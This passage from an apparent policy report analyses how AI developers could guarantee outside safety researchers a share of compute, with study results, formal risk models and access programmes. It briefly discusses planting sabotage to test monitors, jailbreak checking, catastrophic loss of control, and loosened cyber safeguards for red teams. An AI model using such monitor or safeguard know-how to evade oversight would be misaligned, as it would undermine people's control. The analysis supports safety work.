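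The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, partly by AISI researchers, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data fed to a model for tabular data has drifted from the model's assumptions. For each paper's question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and access to the web.

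The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, though nearly all the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the graders' own. They tested these on small datasets, many artificial or picked by hand, and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

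More capacity probably would not have fixed either paper. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and Kirgis and colleagues think extra time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. When they repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and failed in similar ways.

Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to deliver a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. Some of the core team have argued publicly that runaway superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, so their disclosed biases would tend to run against the agents.

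Other researchers reached a similar result with a different design. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark published in October, scientists suggested a follow-up to an existing paper and listed the conditions it had to meet. Agents received the paper with its code and data. They readily produced work that looked like a follow-up paper, but none of it met the conditions.

### Why checking is the bottleneck

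When a program can score the work, an agent can try 150 methods and learn from each one, and people need to examine only the best few. Open questions have no such automatic score, so an expert has to read each result. Kirgis and colleagues graded only two papers, partly because grading each one took an expert days.

AI reviewers may eventually do some of this checking. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents several such reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about 15 rounds. It found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Another automated reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were poor, so we can't tell whether the stricter reviewer would have recognized a good one.

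Mathematicians can check formal proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every step. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, and that putting it into Lean and checking it took another 17. Mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report later that month, partly to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matched the claim. Safety research has no equivalent of Lean for a claim such as "this model has no hidden goals".

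Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University also ran swarms of agents themselves on problems in optimization and physical science. They gave the agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could check. The researchers estimate that a full review would take months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. This was not safety research, but a small outside group that suddenly received many more agents would be in a similar position.

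A much larger team had the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output per engineer nearly doubled after ten months. The company's proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

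| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. Most of the extra work went to automated reviewers or to people who approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later had to reverse didn't rise, although He and colleagues caution that this measure misses faults that emerge slowly. Safety researchers would have more reason to worry, because a wrong conclusion about a model's goals could go unnoticed until the model was in use, whereas bad code often breaks visibly.

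### How much a small team could use

Nobody seems to have measured how many agents one safety researcher can supervise well, but a rough calculation shows that the number depends heavily on the type of problem. Suppose a researcher needs 16 hours to judge the result of one six-day run on an open question and has 20 hours a week for judging. She can assess 1.25 runs a week, or 180 agent-hours, which is slightly more than one agent working around the clock. Ten such researchers could keep about 11 agents busy. If the problem has a reliable score, she might run 50 agents and examine only the winning methods, though at some point extra agents would stop finding better ones. She would also have to build the score first. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark.

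A small team with many agents should therefore look for problems where it can easily recognize success. One is repairing known failures in open-weight models, for which Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) released an open-source agent in *A3*. Another is improving a monitor, because the team can plant sabotage and measure how much of it the monitor catches. Jailbreaks can be hard to find, but anyone can confirm that one works by running it again. Agents could also rerun developers' published safety experiments where the code and models are public. Kirgis and colleagues, citing other work, report that agents now reproduce published research far better than they did two years ago.

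Building tests may be the most useful job for outside researchers. Both Anthropic studies conclude that agents can optimize whatever people can measure well, and Wen and colleagues say the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. An outside group could write tests and keep them secret from the developer and its agents, which would make them much harder to game. But people would do most of this work, so it might use little of any reserved research capacity.

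Agents are poorly suited to deciding whether a model is safe to release or finding a failure that nobody has described yet. Chen and colleagues expect their agents to struggle with undescribed failures, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimize. They also cite an argument that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks like these, because people may misjudge the work and miss its errors.

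These results make a clearer case for giving outsiders better access than for giving them a large amount of computing. Apart from the experiments on Anthropic's own models, both Anthropic studies used agents that any customer could buy and small models that anyone could download. An outside group with $18,000 could have run the weak-to-strong study, but it could not have learned that one of the best methods did nothing for Claude Sonnet 4, because that trial needed Anthropic's own training system.

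It is unclear how far Anthropic's results would hold elsewhere, because the company picked the problems, set the rules for the human comparison and supplied the agents. In the August study, Claude models also did the monitoring. An outside group could use the published code and data to repeat the weak-to-strong study with its own tests. The independent studies offer less evidence about safety work, since only one of their questions was clearly about AI safety. No outside safety group has yet published comparable evidence from its own research.

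The independent evidence on open questions also lags behind the best models. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test Claude Fable 5 but couldn't because of Anthropic's limits on it, and were still trying to get access when they published. By OpenAI's own count, its agents improved quickly between March and October, so the results with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol may understate what the newest agents can do.

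## What a guaranteed share would consist of, and how large it might be

A developer that guarantees outside safety groups a share of its research capacity has to choose a unit, such as agent-hours, and a total from which the share is taken. These choices affect what researchers receive at least as much as the promised percentage does. They also determine who can check the promise, because researchers can count what they receive, but only someone with access to the developer's records can tell what fraction of the total it was.

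### Six possible units

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | How it can lose its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of the developer's compute | Chip time or spending set aside, relative to a total | Auditors with access to company records | Old chips, off-peak hours, a total that shrinks on paper |
| Agent-hours | Number of agents times their running time | Recipients, from their own logs | Weaker models, slow service, hours nobody can use |
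| Token credits | Text processed, at a stated price | Recipients, from their bills | Price rises, expiry dates, excluded models |
| Priority in a queue | How soon a request runs when chips are busy | Recipients can time their own requests, but only the developer sees the whole queue | Low usage caps, many other users with equal priority |
| Price at cost | The developer's markup | Accountants with access to the books | A broad definition of cost, no chips available at that price |
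| Same model on the same day as staff | The delay between staff's first use and outsiders' | Auditors or employees who know the internal dates | Pilot teams that don't count as staff, stricter filters, tight rate limits |

A share set as a percentage of compute grows with the developer, so it suits a guarantee meant to last, but it is hard to audit. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026) quotes Anthropic's October registration statement, which describes the company's compute as a single pool assessed "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Anthropic's estimate that safety takes about 6% of its research compute covers one week and relies on best-effort labels. An auditor would need much better records to confirm that Anthropic had set aside 1%.

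*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by AI Futures Project, whose uplift forecasts Nardo used, suggests that outside auditors work inside the companies with roughly the access of privileged employees. The auditors could check the percentage, but also would have to check the quality of what the company hands over. If the rule counts chips without regard to their speed, the developer can give away its oldest ones.

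Agent-hours are easier for recipients to count. However, an agent that runs at half speed does half the work in an hour, and an agent on a weak model may not finish the task at all. A developer could also offer hours in the gaps between its own jobs, which would work for scoring a large batch of monitor transcripts overnight but not for a six-day run that can't be interrupted.

Companies already know how to issue token credits, and METR has received them. The value of the credits depends on a price the developer sets. If the price doubles, a $1 million credit buys half as much, so the grant would have to fix the price for its whole term. Credits also cost the developer less than their face value if the list price includes a markup.

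Neither priority nor a price at cost determines how much capacity a group gets. Priority is useful when chips are scarce, and Anthropic says in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. But if the developer also caps each group's use, a group's requests will run promptly only until it reaches the cap. A price at cost depends on what counts as cost, which could be just the chips and electricity that serve a request or could include part of what the developer spent on training the model. Even a price that reflects the true cost doesn't help a group if the developer has no chips available.

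A right to use the same model on the same day as staff would cover even models that a company never releases. The developer could weaken this right by choosing which day counts. If it began only when most employees could use a model, which is the date METR uses, a few hundred researchers could work with the model for months before outsiders were entitled to it.

Another AI Futures Project proposal would forbid companies to use a model for AI research until about nine months after they finish training it. The group expects that companies would then release models to the public before using them for their own research, so a same-day right would add little. Ideally, though, the ban would exempt safety research. If the exemption covered only a company's own safety staff, outside groups would fall behind in the work the guarantee is meant to support.

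Developers could also use the work of the agents they lend out as training data. The AI Futures Project worries that a company could have customers generate training data for it, and suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. A guaranteed share would need the same rule for the logs of outside groups' agents.

A guarantee that combined several units of measurement would be harder to make worthless. For example, a developer could promise a number of agent-hours on the best model its research staff use, at the speed they get, and recalculate the number every quarter as a percentage of its own research agents' hours. Recipients could check the hours and speed themselves, while auditors would check the calculation and confirm which model the staff were using.

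### From a percentage to an amount

The arithmetic is simple:

guaranteed amount = share × defined total

Anthropic was running about 30,000 research and engineering agents in August, so a 1% share would be about 300 agents. If they ran all year, they would supply 300 × 8,760 hours, or about 2.6 million agent-hours. That is enough for more than 3,000 studies the size of Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, which took 800 agent-hours.

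The 2.6 million figure assumes that the agents are working the whole time they count as running. If the 80% idle time that Anthropic reports for Claude sessions also applies to these agents, 300 of them would do about as much work as 60 agents working continuously, and a guarantee written in active hours would be about 526,000 hours a year.

The amount a given percentage provides depends greatly on the total it is taken from. Gan reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion a year at that rate. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. The table combines these figures with the 6% safety estimate and the roughly $4 an hour that agents cost in Anthropic's August study. The results are rough because the figures cover different periods and the safety row treats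 all spending not used to serve paying customers as research.

| Defined total, at Anthropic | Approximate size per year | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $22 billion | $222 million |
| Everything except paying customers (73%) | $16 billion | $162 million |
| Research and engineering agents, at $4 an hour | $1.05 billion | $10.5 million |
| Safety research (6% of the second row) | $1 billion | $10 million |

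A developer that promised outside researchers 1% of its agents would give them about a twentieth as much compute as if it promised 1% of its compute. A large part of the difference is the compute used for training runs and experiments, which is not counted in the compute needed to run the agents.

A developer can also shrink the total without cutting any research. It can classify more agents as product engineering if the guarantee covers "research agents", or rent chips instead of buying them if the guarantee covers chips it owns. The definition should therefore use a figure that the company already has reasons to report accurately, such as the compute expense in its audited accounts.

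A fixed amount avoids disputes over the developer's total capacity, but it becomes a smaller share as the developer grows. Gan's scenario has compute doubling every six months, which matches the growth of Anthropic's spending between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If the number of agents grew at the same rate, 300 agents would fall from 1% of the total to 0.25% within a year. A percentage with a fixed minimum would protect recipients if the developer grew or understated its total.

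A government could calculate the share from a larger total than one company's computing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A levy on all large AI data centres would therefore draw on much more hardware than a duty on frontier developers. But it would not give outside researchers the right to use the developers' unreleased models.

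### Why agents need experiment compute

A group with many agents and few chips would soon run out of experiments to do. The number it can complete in a week is roughly the smaller of two limits:

experiments = min(A / a, C / c)

A is the agent-hours available in the week, and a is the agent-hours each experiment takes. C is the chip-hours available in the week for running experiments, and c is the chip-hours each experiment takes.

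The numbers in the next table are illustrative. Suppose a group has 300 agents and 40 chips. The agents supply 50,400 agent-hours a week, and each experiment takes an agent three hours to design, code and analyse. With unlimited chips, they could do 16,800 experiments a week.

| Type of experiment | Chip-hours each | Chips needed to keep 300 agents busy | Experiments a week with 40 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
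| Rewording a monitor's instructions | 0.1 | 10 | 16,800 |
| Retraining a small model | 8 | 800 | 840 |
| Training a larger model | 1,000 | 100,000 | 7 |

When the group is retraining small models, 15 agents are enough to do all 840 experiments, and the other 285 have nothing to test. Giving the group another 300 agents would produce no more results, but doubling its chips would double the number.

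In Chen and colleagues' study, five agents completed about 150 half-hour training runs in 48 hours. This suggests that 300 agents running similarly small experiments would keep about 90 chips busy with training alone, which is a modest number for a funder but more than many university groups have.

The formula is too strict in one respect, because agents can do useful work without running experiments. They can read logs, check published code, write software or review the literature. Agents short of chips can also look for tests that need less computing power. But a group studying how training produces bad behaviour, for instance, could make little progress by reading and coding alone.

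Outside groups can rent chips for experiments on small open-weight models, so a guarantee doesn't have to supply all of the experiment compute. Experiments on an unreleased model have to run on the developer's systems unless the developer shares the model's parameters, so for those the guarantee would have to cover fine-tuning and test runs as well as the agents.

### Proposed sizes

Earlier proposals concerned how much developers should spend on safety in total. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to alignment. In 2024, as Gan recounts, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither the pledge nor the proposal reserved anything for outside groups.

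Anthropic's 6% is the nearest thing to a current figure. If it is typical of the company, safety research's share would have to grow more than fivefold to reach a third. The comparison is loose because the 2024 call was about budgets and included ethical use, while Anthropic measured one week of research compute. Gan also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September, commits them to internal controls and independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety.

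The closest proposal to a guaranteed share comes from the AI Futures Project. Companies would have to devote a minimum fraction of their compute, for example 25%, to transparent safety research or donate it to outside AI safety nonprofits. The group credits the safety researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the idea. The group would also require that about 70% of compute serve outside customers, which would leave 5% for capability research.

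The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, because a regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would then pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But a company that must publish everything may keep its production code and newest methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety results less relevant to its real models.

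The AI Futures Project would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the rules seemed to work. It also recommends pilots at 5% to 20%. The proposal gives no figure for how much a company should donate, so a company could meet the whole requirement with its own staff.

Donating even a small part of 25% would overwhelm today's nonprofits. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before GPT-6 came out, gives rough guesses of about $5 million a year for METR's budget and $15 million for Apollo Research's. One percent of Anthropic's compute spending, at its second-quarter rate, would be about 11 times those two budgets combined, and a tenth of a percent would still slightly exceed their total.

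Outside groups would also need people to direct the work. Based on the earlier rough estimate of how much one researcher can check, 300 agents working on open questions would need about 280 researchers, though half a dozen might be enough if every problem had a reliable score. A guarantee could therefore begin at a small fraction of 1% of a developer's total compute and still change what outside groups can do. If outside groups used most of it, the guarantee could require the developer to raise the amount on a schedule agreed beforehand. The first year's use would be a poor guide to the right size, because many groups would still be hiring.

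### Gan's model of dividing compute

Gan asks a different question about size, which is where extra safety compute should come from. The answer depends on a model of a single developer during the period between the automated coder and TED-AI, the two milestones in the AI Futures forecasts. The developer divides its compute among three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. The developer's capability, F, rises from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, and the speed depends on how much compute research gets and how much the current model helps:

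speed of progress = φ(F) × √(x × K)

A developer's speed varies with the square root of its research share, so a developer that halves that share still moves at about 71% of its former speed. The function φ(F) rises tenfold over the period, as better models speed up research.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

monthly gain in S = σ × [½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)]

Gan takes a safety share of 5% as normal, and the bracket equals 1 at that share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and might come, for instance, from studying models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

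Knowledge reduces the hazard, which is the monthly risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F for another month, and the term with k(F) is the danger of moving to a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to S halves both. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

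Gan takes the most important starting values from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumes that the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers, and sets σ so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%. Gan says these values are judgments and assumptions. Nobody has measured σ. The paper also reports results for a starting risk of 25%. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations.

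Suppose a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. If the added safety compute comes entirely from customers, the safety share rises from 5% to 14.8%, learning speeds up by about 36%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer spends more of the safety compute early, the probability falls to 51% instead, with the same loss to customers. The safety share then starts at more than a third of all compute and drops back to 5% by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. Spending early works better because knowledge gained early protects against every later risk, and because early compute is worth less to customers while the models are weaker.

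The AI Futures Project's plan instead raises the share from 5% to 25%, because regulators and companies need time to learn how to enforce it. Gan's model does not include this learning period. Outside groups would also need time to hire people and build tools, so a large early share could go unused. If Gan's timing is right, though, these delays are a reason to start pilots soon rather than wait for the automated coder.

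### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of AI progress unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability but also means more months spent with each dangerous model. In Gan's baseline, the slowdown improves safety overall, and a unit of compute taken from research cuts the hazard 25% more than one taken from customers. But slower research also delays better models for customers, and delays the point when the developer can shift compute from research to serving them.

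Gan therefore gives a threshold. If customers could use more than 63.5% of the developer's compute once development reaches the endpoint, taking compute from customers requires less sacrifice than taking it from capability research. If they could use less, the reverse is true. The threshold depends on how much the regulator is willing to sacrifice. If it will accept customers losing about 30% of services, capability research is the better source even if customers could use all the compute that research frees up.

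The threshold also depends heavily on the assumptions. In the baseline, the value of services to customers rises with the square root of the amount. If Gan replaces the square root with a fourth root, which makes extra services matter less, the threshold rises to 240%. No customer share can reach that, so the compute should come from capability research. With a power of three-quarters, the threshold falls to 43%, and the compute should come from customers even if they couldn't use the compute that research frees up. Gan presents this as a choice about how to value services, and no measurement settles it.

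For Anthropic, the model's answer is capability research. The answer changes when research takes more than 64% of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so research alone could be below 64%.

### Promises about risk and delay

In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses almost the same model to ask whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly hazard and a deadline for capability milestones. Under the deadline, no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the leader. Both promises depend on the productivity of safety research, which Gan calls *a*. When *a* is 1, a month of research at the normal share removes 8.3% of all later hazard, the figure fitted to the AI Futures judgments.

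Before development finishes, safety knowledge has to bring the final model's hazard below the ceiling, which takes a minimum time, T:

T ≥ ln(h(1) / ceiling) / (a × σ × ȳ)

The numerator is the amount of knowledge required. The denominator is the fastest possible rate of learning, where ȳ is the speed-up from putting all compute into safety. In the scenario, the final model's hazard without any safety knowledge is about 57 times the ceiling, so the numerator is ln 57, or about 4.05. The fastest learning rate is 0.236 a month when a = 1, so T is at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the 12 extra that the deadline allows. If a is below 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57, the developer cannot keep both promises under any policy.

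Gan also describes a policy that does keep them if a is at least 0.69. The developer spends a year with all its compute on safety research and then follows its original development path. Because total compute has quadrupled by then, the developer needs only 12.5% of it for capability research to move at the original speed, and most of the rest can stay on safety. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% when a = 0.69. But customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

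A fixed minimum for safety compute, by contrast, commits the developer to a level of effort and leaves the risk uncertain. Gan simulates minimums that put 25% of compute into safety and leave 7.7% for capability research. If safety research produces nothing, these minimums raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower progress means more time with dangerous models. Under ten other assumptions about how safety research works, they lower it by 15 to 71 points.

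These results show why the productivity of safety research is worth measuring. A regulator with better evidence about a could promise more, or charge customers less for the same promise. Outside groups would be well placed to collect some of that evidence, since a developer that wants to avoid a strict rule has reasons to report a favourable number. But Gan's scenario takes the evidence as given and does not model who produces it.

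### What the models leave out about outside compute

Gan's model has a single safety share and does not distinguish a developer's own safety team from an outside nonprofit. Gan lists the AI Futures Project's compute minimums among the rules for study but omits the option of donating compute to nonprofits. The developer in the model has no aims of its own and carries out the regulator's allocation, so the model can't show the value of independence from the developer.

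The model also treats compute as the only input to safety research that a regulator can vary, and has no term for the people outside groups would add. It has no step in which developers adopt findings, so knowledge protects every later AI model as soon as someone produces it. But outside research that a developer ignores would not make its models safer, although it might still help governments and the public judge them.

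Half of the learning in Gan's model requires no dedicated compute and may come from watching the developer's own models in use. Outsiders would get much less of it unless the guarantee also let them study those models.

### Who would give up the compute

The results below are calculated by applying Gan's equations to a share of 1% of total compute, starting from the normal division of 50%, 5% and 45%. The calculation includes an added assumption that a developer either adopts outside findings as readily as its own or ignores them.

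| Source of the 1% | Cost | Safety learning if the developer adopts the findings | Safety learning if it ignores them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers (45% to 44%) | About 1.1% of customer services during the period | 4.8% faster | No change |
| Capability research (50% to 49%) | Development finishes about three days later | 4.8% faster | No change |
| The developer's own safety research (5% to 4%) | None to customers or capability research | No change | 5.3% slower |

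Taking the compute from the developer's own safety budget is the cheapest option for the company and the worst for safety, because at best it moves work from one group to another. It could still be worth doing if the outside group used the compute better, for example on a question the company would rather avoid, but it would not add to the total amount of safety research.

The AI Futures Project's minimum would tempt companies to donate compute in place of doing their own safety research, because both count towards the same 25%. A company that would otherwise do only as much safety work as the rule requires would cut its own by one point for every point it donated. In estimating the side effects of safety research, the group assumes that 25 points of safety compute advance capabilities as much as 5 points of ordinary capability research would. By the same ratio, an outside share of 1% taken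 from capability research would offset about a fifth of the slowdown it caused.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government act only once automated AI research passes a risk threshold. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from the dangerous activities to serving customers or to research that makes further automation safer. A guarantee could direct part of the freed compute to outside groups, and so settle in advance that their share came from capability research. But outside groups would receive nothing before the threshold, when Gan's model suggests that safety research is worth most.

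Another approach is to take the outside share from total compute and forbid the developer to reduce its own safety research. Some grant programmes have a similar condition, known as maintenance of effort, which stops recipients from using the grant to replace money they were already spending. To enforce this condition, an auditor would need a reliable record of how much compute the developer's safety teams used before the guarantee began, and Anthropic's one week of best-effort labels would not be enough.

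## Voluntary commitments by developers

A developer could reserve capacity for outside safety groups without waiting for a law. Companies already give outsiders credits, grants and, in a few cases, access to models the public cannot buy. The most generous programmes are for cybersecurity, while safety researchers mostly get small credits for models already on sale.

### Credits, fellowships and grants

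| Programme | What a recipient gets | Kind of access | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program | Usually $1,000 in credits for public models | Use, plus study by prompting | Open, monthly reviews |
| OpenAI's Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models, valid for a year | Use, plus study by prompting | Open, quarterly reviews |
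| OpenAI's early access for safety testing | Unreleased models to test | Study | Closed to applications since January 2025 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend, compute, credits and mentoring | Use, without internal systems | Cohort runs to February 2027 |
| The Alignment Project | Up to £1 million in funding | None directly | Closed to applications |
| Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits for work on open-weight models | Study, by retraining | Announced in August 2026 |

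The two credit programmes pay for very little work by agents. Agents cost $4 an hour in Anthropic's August study, and at that rate $1,000 buys 250 hours, or about ten days, of one agent's time. Kirgis and colleagues allotted each of their agents three times as much for a single question. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, a list from around the time of GPT-4o, already gave Anthropic's usual credit as $1,000. The amount has stayed the same while researchers have gone from asking models questions to running agents for days.

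According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the company reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and does not explain rejections. The programme's credits do not cover unreleased models or fine-tuning. Recipients must follow the same usage policy as any customer, which creates difficulties for research that involves getting models to misbehave. Researchers who work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them, and those who study jailbreaks can apply to a bug bounty programme. OpenAI also requires recipients to follow its usage policies, and is especially interested in applicants with little money of their own.

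Anthropic offers scientists in other fields up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science programme, 50 times the usual safety credit. It has extended the programme beyond biology and lets any researcher apply, so some alignment projects might qualify. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) announces grants of up to $50,000 for safety work, in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. A group that wanted to repair small open-weight models, as Anthropic's agents did in August, would probably get more from these grants than from either $1,000 programme.

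Only one programme in the table, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, offered unreleased models. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to use its next models to build evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how those models could cause serious harm. Researchers could study the models, but the offer didn't cover using them for other work. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. Anthropic gives only a few testing partners access to its unreleased models.

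Fellowships provide more compute but less independence. Anthropic started its Fellows Program in 2024, planning for 10 to 15 fellows to work full-time for six months with Anthropic mentors. The 2026 version lasted four months and provided about $15,000 a month for compute, a total of 60 times the usual credit. More than 40% of the first cohort then joined Anthropic, so the programme is partly a way to recruit. OpenAI gives its fellows a stipend, compute and credits but no access to internal systems. Its first cohort began on 14 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

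Developers also pay into funds that others run. OpenAI granted $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund has more than £27 million, and its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Recipients can use the money to hire staff and rent chips, and OpenAI can't take it back if its priorities change. However, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

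### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the closest precedent for a guaranteed share, because it gave outside organisations access to a model the public could not use and a large budget for using it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company launched the programme on 7 April with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased general-purpose model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

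Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. If Anthropic had divided the credits evenly among the first 50 or so organisations, each would have received about $2 million, or 2,000 times a safety researcher's usual credit. The total was nearly ten times what 1% of Anthropic's research and engineering agents would cost for a year at $4 an hour. So a company can provide this much capacity to outsiders when it wants to, although the credits cost it less than their value at list price.

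On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity program, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access.

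The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). These are Anthropic's own figures, from a survey of some of its partners, and the company thinks they undercount the effect. Cybersecurity suits a programme like this because partners can confirm that a flaw is real, and Anthropic can report the total. By June, however, Anthropic was describing verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck, and safety researchers would face the same problem with many more agents.

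Glasswing left out safety groups mainly because its purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It chose organisations by the importance of their software, and no safety nonprofit maintains code that 100 million people depend on. Several of the launch partners, including Amazon and Google, also supply Anthropic with computing power and capital, which no safety group can match. Cleo Nardo adds that officials could easily see why cyberdefence mattered but might struggle to see the point of, for example, speculative work on the long-term future.

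In June Anthropic named "safety testers" among the groups it would prioritise in later expansions, but did not define the term. When it reorganised the programme in October, none of the new categories was for AI safety research.

### Trusted access for cybersecurity and biology

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens Claude's cyber safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. The test results in the table cover 50 attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 at multistage cyber operations and come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

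| Tier | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks | 0 | 34 |
| Specialized | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None | Not reported | Not reported |

For users without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Existing Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier, where Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. OpenAI also vets security researchers before giving them its more capable cyber models (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

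Some outside safety groups could benefit from the Defense tier, for which nonprofits, universities and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply. Redwood Research, for example, has said that cyber safeguards got in the way of its work. But a group that needed a model to carry out a realistic attack, such as to test whether a monitor would catch it, would probably need the Red Team tier. An in-house red team has to prove it has a security programme, with evidence such as an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year, and show that its members are skilled in offensive testing. A ten-person alignment nonprofit may have neither. The standard approval also covers security work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, and a study of a model's hidden goals doesn't obviously fit that description.

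Anthropic has published much less about access for biology than about its cyber programme, which has public criteria, lists of acceptable evidence and target dates that let applicants judge their chances before applying. Its Fable models block professional biology questions, so scientists in biology and chemistry had to use the older Opus models while the company worked with the US government on a separate programme. IntuitionLabs (2026) described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only in September. Life scientists can now apply through it for Mythos 5.2, the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

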